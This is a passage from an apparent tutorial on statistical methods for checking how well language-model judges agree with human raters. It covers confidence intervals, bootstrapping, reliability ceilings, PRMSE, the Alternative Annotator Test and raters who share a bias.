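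People sometimes rate two answers equally, so *Ties Matter* (2023) allows three outcomes for each pair: one answer is better, the other is better, or they tie. A metric gets credit for predicting a human tie. Many metrics produce long decimals that almost never tie exactly, so the method also finds a threshold for each metric and counts any smaller difference as a tie. WMT uses this measure for single translations.

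### How many items are enough

Even with a well-chosen set of items, another sample of the same kind would give different numbers. To find a confidence interval for r, researchers usually convert it with Fisher's transformation:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The standard error of *z* is about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back, gives a 95% interval for r. With an r of 0.70, the intervals are:

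| Items | 95% interval for r |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.62 to 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

A correlation from 50 items could come from either a mediocre judge or a very good one. With only a handful, r can take almost any value. In Mathur and colleagues' German–English data, the correlation between BLEU's scores and human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems.

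The bootstrap is the usual way to estimate how much RMSE depends on the choice of test items. A computer draws *n* items at random from the *n* in the test, each with its pair of ratings, and puts each item back before drawing the next, so some items can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the RMSE of the new set and repeats the draw and calculation at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero, an RMSE of 1 from 50 items has an interval of very roughly 0.8 to 1.2. Rare large errors make the interval wider, but the bootstrap can miss this if none of the test items has one.

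The earlier judge with a single four-point miss is an extreme example. Its RMSE on five items was 1.79. A third of the bootstrap samples leave out the item it got wrong and have an RMSE of 0, while others include that item three times and have an RMSE of 3.10. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 3.10, so the five items provide almost no information about the judge's RMSE on other items.

Answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence, so each resample should consist of whole prompts with all their answers. Landesberg did this and found an interval of 0.23 to 0.30 for the within-prompt correlation.

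Two judges being compared have usually rated the same items and tend to make similar errors on them, so a set that is hard for one is hard for the other. A paired test accounts for this and can detect a difference that an unpaired test misses. Suppose the judges' MSEs on 200 items are 1.0 and 0.8, and their errors follow a bell curve around zero. If they had rated different items, the 95% interval for the difference in MSE would be −0.05 to 0.45, which includes zero. If they rated the same items and their errors correlate at 0.65, as Kim and colleagues found for typical pairs of models, the interval is 0.01 to 0.39, which excludes zero.

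To get this benefit from the bootstrap, a researcher resamples the items many times, computes both judges' RMSEs on each resample, and builds the interval from the differences. Checking whether the judges' separate intervals overlap is not a substitute, because they can overlap even when one judge is clearly better. The same procedure works for r, as does Williams's test, which accounts for the correlation between the two judges' ratings. WMT uses a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps the two metrics' scores item by item and checks how often the resulting gap is as large as the real one.

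## How far the human ratings can serve as the standard

A model's r and RMSE depend on which items are sampled and which people rate them. Both formulas treat the human rating as the truth, but it is usually an average of ratings from a few people who disagree, so part of the model's apparent error is noise in the human ratings. Researchers can estimate this noise and allow for it. They have more difficulty deciding what to do when several ratings are reasonable, or when the raters all make the same mistake.

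### The limits that noise sets

Imagine that a very large number of people rated an item, and call their average the item's underlying rating. One person's rating is the underlying rating plus noise, which includes carelessness, personal taste and a habit of rating high or low. Write $\sigma_t^2$ for the variance of the underlying ratings across items and $\sigma_e^2$ for the variance of the noise in one rating. If *k* people rate each item independently, the noise in their average has a variance of $\sigma_e^2/k$. The reliability of the reference ratings is the share of their variance that is not noise:

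$$R = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2/k} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{s_h^2}$$

Researchers usually estimate it with a form of the intraclass correlation.

Now take a perfect judge, which gives every item its underlying rating. No judge can expect to do better, because nobody can predict the noise. The noise is unrelated to the underlying ratings, so the average product of the judge's deviations and the reference's deviations is $\sigma_t^2$. Dividing by the two spreads gives the judge's correlation:

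$$r_{\text{max}} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t\,s_h} = \sqrt{R}$$

With a reliability of 0.64, even a perfect judge has an expected r of only 0.80. Its squared error is not zero either, because it misses each reference rating by the noise in that rating:

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{min}} = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k} = (1-R)\,s_h^2$$

So with a reliability of 0.64, the RMSE cannot be expected to fall below 0.6 times the human spread.

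Adding raters changes both limits. In the table, the underlying ratings have a spread of 1 point, and the noise in one person's rating has a spread of 1.5 points.

| Raters per item | Reliability | Highest expected r | Lowest expected RMSE | RMSE of the constant baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 1.07 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 1.02 |

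Halving the lowest RMSE takes four times as many raters. The ceiling on r rises quickly at first and then hardly at all.

With four raters, the perfect judge's ratings have a spread of 1 point, while noise widens the spread of the reference ratings to 1.25. A researcher who expects the two spreads to match would wrongly conclude that the judge's ratings vary too little. The concordance coefficient also penalizes this difference in spread, and gives the perfect judge 0.78.

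If a judge's correlation with the underlying ratings is *c*, its expected correlation with the reference ratings is $c\sqrt{R}$, so dividing the observed r by $\sqrt{R}$ estimates *c*. Cooper and colleagues estimate a ceiling of 0.85 for LMCA, which implies a reliability of about 0.72. A judge with an r of 0.60 on that dataset would therefore have a correlation of about 0.71 with the experts' underlying ratings.

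Noise in the human ratings does not always explain a low correlation. The nine raters in Tiwari's study agreed so closely that a judge could have reached a correlation above 0.99, so the two judges' low correlations are due to errors in the judges' own ratings.

### Taking the noise out of the error

In automated essay scoring, researchers sometimes use a measure called the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). It subtracts the noise from the judge's squared error and from the variance of the reference ratings:

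$$\text{PRMSE} = 1-\frac{\text{MSE}-\sigma_e^2/k}{s_h^2-\sigma_e^2/k}$$

PRMSE is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that only matches the constant baseline, and negative for one that does worse.

Suppose a judge's ratings differ from the underlying ratings by random errors with a spread of 0.5 points, and the human ratings are like those in the table. With one human rater per item, the judge has an r of 0.50 and an RMSE of 1.58. With 16 raters per item, the same judge has an r of 0.84 and an RMSE of 0.63. Its PRMSE is 0.75 in both cases. A reader who compared only the r or RMSE values would think the second result came from a much better judge.

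Estimating $\sigma_e^2$ requires at least two ratings of some items. One estimate is half the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same item. The correction doesn't remove the error caused by an offset or a wrong spread in the model's ratings, so PRMSE still measures the size of the model's errors. In Kolling and colleagues' study of word properties, for example, the models have a PRMSE of about −0.2 for words presented without a sentence.

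### A study with two human baselines

Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, show how a ceiling can change how a correlation is interpreted. They collected 316 descriptions of people's appearance, such as "a chiseled jawline". They asked 304 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has each feature. Each description received about 17 ratings per gender. Sixteen language models answered the same questions. They use r as their main measure and RMSE as a second one.

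Wan and colleagues compare the models' correlations with two human baselines. The first is the leave-one-out correlation, which they calculate by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's and then averaging the results over people. It is the correlation a typical person would get in the judge's place. The second is $\sqrt{R}$, the expected correlation for a perfect judge. Only $\sqrt{R}$ is a ceiling, although Wan and colleagues use the term for both. A judge with less noise than a typical person can exceed the leave-one-out correlation, and some of the models did.

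GPT-4o's r was lowest for non-binary people, at 0.57, compared with 0.63 for men and 0.74 for women. But the human raters also agreed least about non-binary people, which lowers both baselines. Allowing for this, Wan and colleagues conclude that the models as a group matched human ratings less well for men than for women or non-binary people.

RMSE and r led to different conclusions about the effect of instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The table shows the results for women.

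| Model | RMSE before | RMSE after | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.72 | 1.75 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.77 | 1.75 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.77 | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.17 | 1.07 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

After tuning, all four models' ratings were closer to the human ratings, but three models' ratings correlated less well with them. For non-binary people, tuning reduced Qwen's RMSE from 1.55 to 0.77 but left its r at 0.56.

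Wan and colleagues give no human baseline for RMSE, but their figures allow a rough limit on how much error comes from noise in the human ratings. Individual ratings for women had a standard deviation of 1.88. Even if all of that variation were noise, averaging about 16 ratings would reduce the noise variance to about 0.22, so the lowest expected RMSE is at most 0.47 points. GPT-4o's RMSE for women was 1.10, so noise can explain no more than a fifth of its squared error. Wan and colleagues also trained a model on the human averages, and its RMSE on unseen descriptions was 0.63. Noise could account for up to about half of that model's squared error, so it may have little room to improve.

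The models mostly gave ratings from 3 to 5 and few 6s or 7s, while people used the whole scale. Wan and colleagues see this as a tendency to avoid extreme judgements. That may partly explain the difference, but noise alone spreads individual people's ratings over the scale. A model that always gave each item's average human rating would also rarely use the ends of the scale.

### One rater or the average of many

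It is unfair to compare a judge's correlation with the average of many raters to the correlation between two individual raters, because the average is a less noisy target. Papers often make this comparison and conclude that the judge agrees with people better than people agree with each other.

A fair comparison puts a person in the judge's place. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two raters, and scale each person's ratings to have a variance of 1. The covariance (the average product of deviations) of one rater with another is then $\rho$, and so is the covariance of one rater with the average of *k* others. The variance of that average is $(1+(k-1)\rho)/k$. Dividing the covariance by the two spreads gives

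$$r_{\text{one, average}} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

If two human raters correlate at 0.50 with each other, one rater correlates at 0.67 with the average of ten others. A model that correlates at 0.60 with that average therefore does worse than a typical person would, even though 0.60 is higher than the correlation between two people.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* compares a model's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other. Sixteen managers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated AI-written business decisions for ten scenarios from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Claude's Spearman correlation with the managers' average was 0.715, while the average correlation between two managers was 0.158. The paper interprets this gap as evidence that Claude's ratings match the managers' shared opinion more closely than one manager's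 ratings match another's.

The formula gives an expected correlation of about 0.34 between one manager and the average of the other 15, which reduces Claude's lead from 0.56 to about 0.37. The formula is for Pearson's r, so it is only approximate here. With $\rho$ at 0.158, the average of 16 managers has a reliability of about 0.75, and the highest expected correlation with that average is about 0.87, so Claude came fairly close to the best possible score.

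Claude's ratings also averaged more than a point lower than the managers' (3.53 versus 4.58), a difference that correlation does not measure. Only 57.5% of Claude's ratings were within one point of the managers' average. Noise in individual managers' ratings cannot explain such a large difference between the averages.

The same problem affects error sizes. In Habibullah and colleagues' exam study, the difference of 2.61 points between the two graders is too easy a target for a model whose ratings are compared with the graders' average. A third person grading with the same amount of noise would be expected to differ from that average by 2.61 × √0.75, or about 2.26 points. The best set-up's error was still lower, at 1.64 points.

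Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the judge with each rater separately, as Han and colleagues did with kappa.

### When several ratings are reasonable

The reliability formula assumes that each item has one underlying rating and that disagreement is noise around it. Suppose ten people all rate one comment 4 out of 7 for offensiveness. Five of them rate another comment 1, because they read it as a joke, and the other five rate it 7. Both comments average 4, so a judge that rates both 4 has an RMSE of zero, even though its rating of the second comment is three points away from every human rating.

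Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Beyond correlation* that one overall correlation can hide important differences between human and machine ratings. They recommend grouping items by how much the human raters disagree before measuring the model's performance. This is useful, but r can differ between the groups for reasons unrelated to the model. An average rating of 6.8 out of 7 requires nearly everyone to agree, while an average near 4 may come from agreement or from a split. Items with strong agreement can therefore cover more of the scale, which raises r, and their average human ratings are also less noisy. A model would usually have a higher r on these items even if it rated both groups equally well.

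Another option is to have the judge rate each item many times and compare the distribution of its ratings with the distribution of the human ratings. Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure of this kind. On the second comment, a judge that gave 1 half the time and 7 half the time would score perfectly, and one that always gave 4 would score very badly.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that even the distribution of human ratings can mislead if raters had to choose one answer, because a rater may find two answers reasonable. Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic and 60% call it not toxic. If the 60% think only "not toxic" is reasonable, then 40% of raters accept the label "toxic". If half of the 60% would also have accepted "toxic", then 70% do. A website that removes comments when most people accept the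 label "toxic" should keep the comment in the first case and delete it in the second, but the recorded answers are the same in both.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable, which they call a response set. They compared response sets with ordinary forced choices on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, using nine commercial models as judges. They chose a judge by its agreement with each kind of rating, then measured how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property is. The judge chosen using forced choices could do 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets.

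In an earlier version of the study with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first at rating toxicity when the ranking used forced choices. Mistral Small rose from seventh to first when the ranking used response sets instead. The models also differed in how they settled unclear cases. When a model chose the negative answer on a task about the fluency of summaries, the estimated chance that it would also accept the positive answer ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models.

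However, Guerdan and colleagues collected response sets only from the models. They had only forced choices from people, so they tried a range of assumptions about which other answers the raters would have accepted. The reversals in the rankings therefore show how much the method of collecting ratings could matter, and real response sets from people might produce smaller reversals. Response sets also require a short list of possible answers, so they do not apply directly to a score from 0 to 100.

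The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters when to use it. For ratings that already exist, collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items recovered most of the benefit in simulations by Guerdan and colleagues. They measured agreement by the squared error between the share of people who accept each option and the share of repeated model answers that accept it, rather than between two average ratings.

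### Mistakes that raters share

Averaging more people's ratings removes noise only if their mistakes are independent. If all the raters make the same mistake, it becomes part of the underlying rating, so reliability can be high even when the ratings are wrong.

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found signs that human raters share a mistake when judging AI-written summaries. A summary is usually defined as faithful only if the source document supports every sentence. Most datasets contain just one human verdict per summary, and researchers assume that the raters checked each sentence. Zhang and colleagues suspected that raters instead accept a summary when most of it is right.

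Five open-weight language models judged every sentence as 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful), and their verdicts were then combined in two ways. Taking the minimum follows the definition, under which one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, so a three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence scores 0. Taking the mean gives partial credit, so the same summary scores 0.67. If people follow the definition, their verdicts should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

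On two of the four datasets, the human verdicts correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models. With Qwen3-32B on HaluEval, for instance, r was 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. On the other two datasets, the results were mixed and most of the gaps were small.

Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the minimum completely and the mean only a little. To check this, Zhang and colleagues labelled 492 sentences by hand and found that every model's error rate was below the level at which the comparison would stop being valid. They also examined summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. Of 78 flagged sentences, 61 were unfaithful. This second check is more convincing because it doesn't depend on comparing two correlations, although the sample is small.

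A judge that follows the definition strictly will disagree with the human verdicts on summaries with one bad sentence, while a more lenient judge will agree with them. The lenient judge would therefore score better on both r and RMSE, and adding human raters who are equally lenient would not help.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Even if human ratings are noisy, a researcher may only need to know whether a language model could replace one of the people giving them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test for this. It needs at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. For numerical ratings it works as follows:

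1. Leave out one rater. For each item, compute the RMSE between the judge's rating and the ratings of the remaining people, and the RMSE between the left-out person's rating and the same ratings.
2. Count the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the left-out person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because people cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. Then use a *t*-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly larger than what remains.
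4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose the remaining raters gave an item 3 and 5, the judge gave it 4 and the left-out person gave it 6. The judge's RMSE is √((1 + 1)/2) = 1 and the person's is √((9 + 1)/2) = 2.24, so the judge is closer on this item. This method compares both with the same remaining raters, which avoids the unfair comparison in the managerial study.

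Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On eight of the datasets, at least one model passed with a basic prompt, and better prompts raised that to nine. The results could differ sharply between similar models. On ratings of skin lesions from photographs, Gemini 1.5 Pro had an r of 0.73 and won against all six raters, while GPT-4o had an r of 0.67 and won against none.

They also compare judges by the average share of items on which the judge is at least as close to the other raters as the left-out person is. Ranking the judges by this share usually gave much the same order as ranking them by r, but on SummEval, where three experts rated summaries from 1 to 5, the two orders were nearly opposite.

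| Judge | r | Share of items at least as close as a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Mistral v3 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

Mistral was closest to the experts most often, although its ratings were almost unrelated to theirs. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the experts giving some scores much more often than others, which favors a judge that gives the common scores. None of the six models passed the test here. In trials with three raters and 100 items, adding four rated examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's r to 0.60 and the average share of raters it beat from 0 to 0.77. Calderon and colleagues think the examples led the models to use the scale more as the experts did.

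The test can also be too easy when people disagree a lot. The expected squared distance is $2\sigma_e^2$ between two raters and $\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2$ between a rater and the constant baseline. The baseline is therefore closer to the other raters than a typical person is when $\sigma_t^2$ is smaller than $\sigma_e^2$, or equivalently when two raters correlate at less than 0.50. On a dataset of rated prompts, pairs of raters correlated at 0.41, and GPT-4o-mini won against 92% of the raters with an r of 0.46. The test counts items instead of averaging squared distances, so the baseline would not necessarily have passed. But a researcher should run the baseline through the test before concluding that a judge has any skill.

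The result also depends on the allowance and the number of items. With an allowance of 0.2 and 100 items, a judge has to be about level with a person to win. With 1,000 items, it can win even if the person is closer on 56% of items and the judge on 44%. A pass then means that the judge is good enough given its price, by a standard the researcher chose.

### Too few shared items

All of these methods depend on several people rating the same items, but researchers often divide the items among many raters to save money. The prompts in Calderon and colleagues' collection had an average of 2.26 ratings each. When an item has two ratings and the test leaves one out, the standard for that item is one person's rating.

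Estimates of human agreement are also unreliable when few items have two ratings. If the true correlation between two raters is 0.50, a perfect judge would correlate at 0.71 with one of them, and this is the ceiling for any judge. With only 20 items rated by both, the 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.50 runs from 0.07 to 0.77, which puts the ceiling anywhere from 0.27 to 0.88. A judge with an r of 0.60 could then appear to be far above the ceiling or well below it. With 200 shared items, the interval for the ceiling would narrow to between 0.62 and 0.77. Adding thousands of items with a single rating would make the judge's r more precise but would not improve the estimate of the ceiling.

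*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the replacement test to items that different people have rated. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and a fixed number of human ratings for each, then replaces one of those ratings with the language model's. The model passes if agreement within the mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than agreement within the all-human panels. About 100 items were often enough. On real data, the models passed in about half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. Each item still needs more than one human rating, because agreement can't be measured within a panel of one.

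### Ranking judges with an imperfect reference

Most of these worries matter less when the goal is to compare judges, because noise in the human ratings affects all judges equally if it is independent of them. Each judge's expected r is its correlation with the underlying ratings multiplied by the same $\sqrt{R}$, and its expected MSE is its true squared error plus the same $\sigma_e^2/k$, so the expected order of the judges does not change. For example, two judges with true correlations of 0.90 and 0.70 would have expected correlations of 0.72 and 0.56 against a reference with a reliability of 0.64. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16, so the researcher needs more items to detect it. For comparing judges, many items with one or two ratings each can therefore be more useful than a few items with ten.

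Human ratings can favour the worse of two judges if that judge shares the raters' mistakes. Suppose the true quality of some essays has a standard deviation of 1 point. The raters all favour long essays, which shifts their ratings by amounts that are unrelated to quality and have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A judge that rates quality perfectly has an r of 0.89 and an RMSE of 0.50 against the human ratings. A second judge has the same bias towards long essays, plus random errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. It scores better on both measures, with an r of 0.94 and an RMSE of 0.40, although its RMSE against true quality is 0.64 and the first judge's is zero.

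Language models learn from human writing and often from human ratings, so they may well share such preferences. A researcher can't detect this from r, RMSE, or the agreement among the raters, which would be perfect in this example. The researcher has to find the items on which a good judge and the raters disagree and have someone check them against the definition, as Zhang and colleagues did with the flagged sentences.
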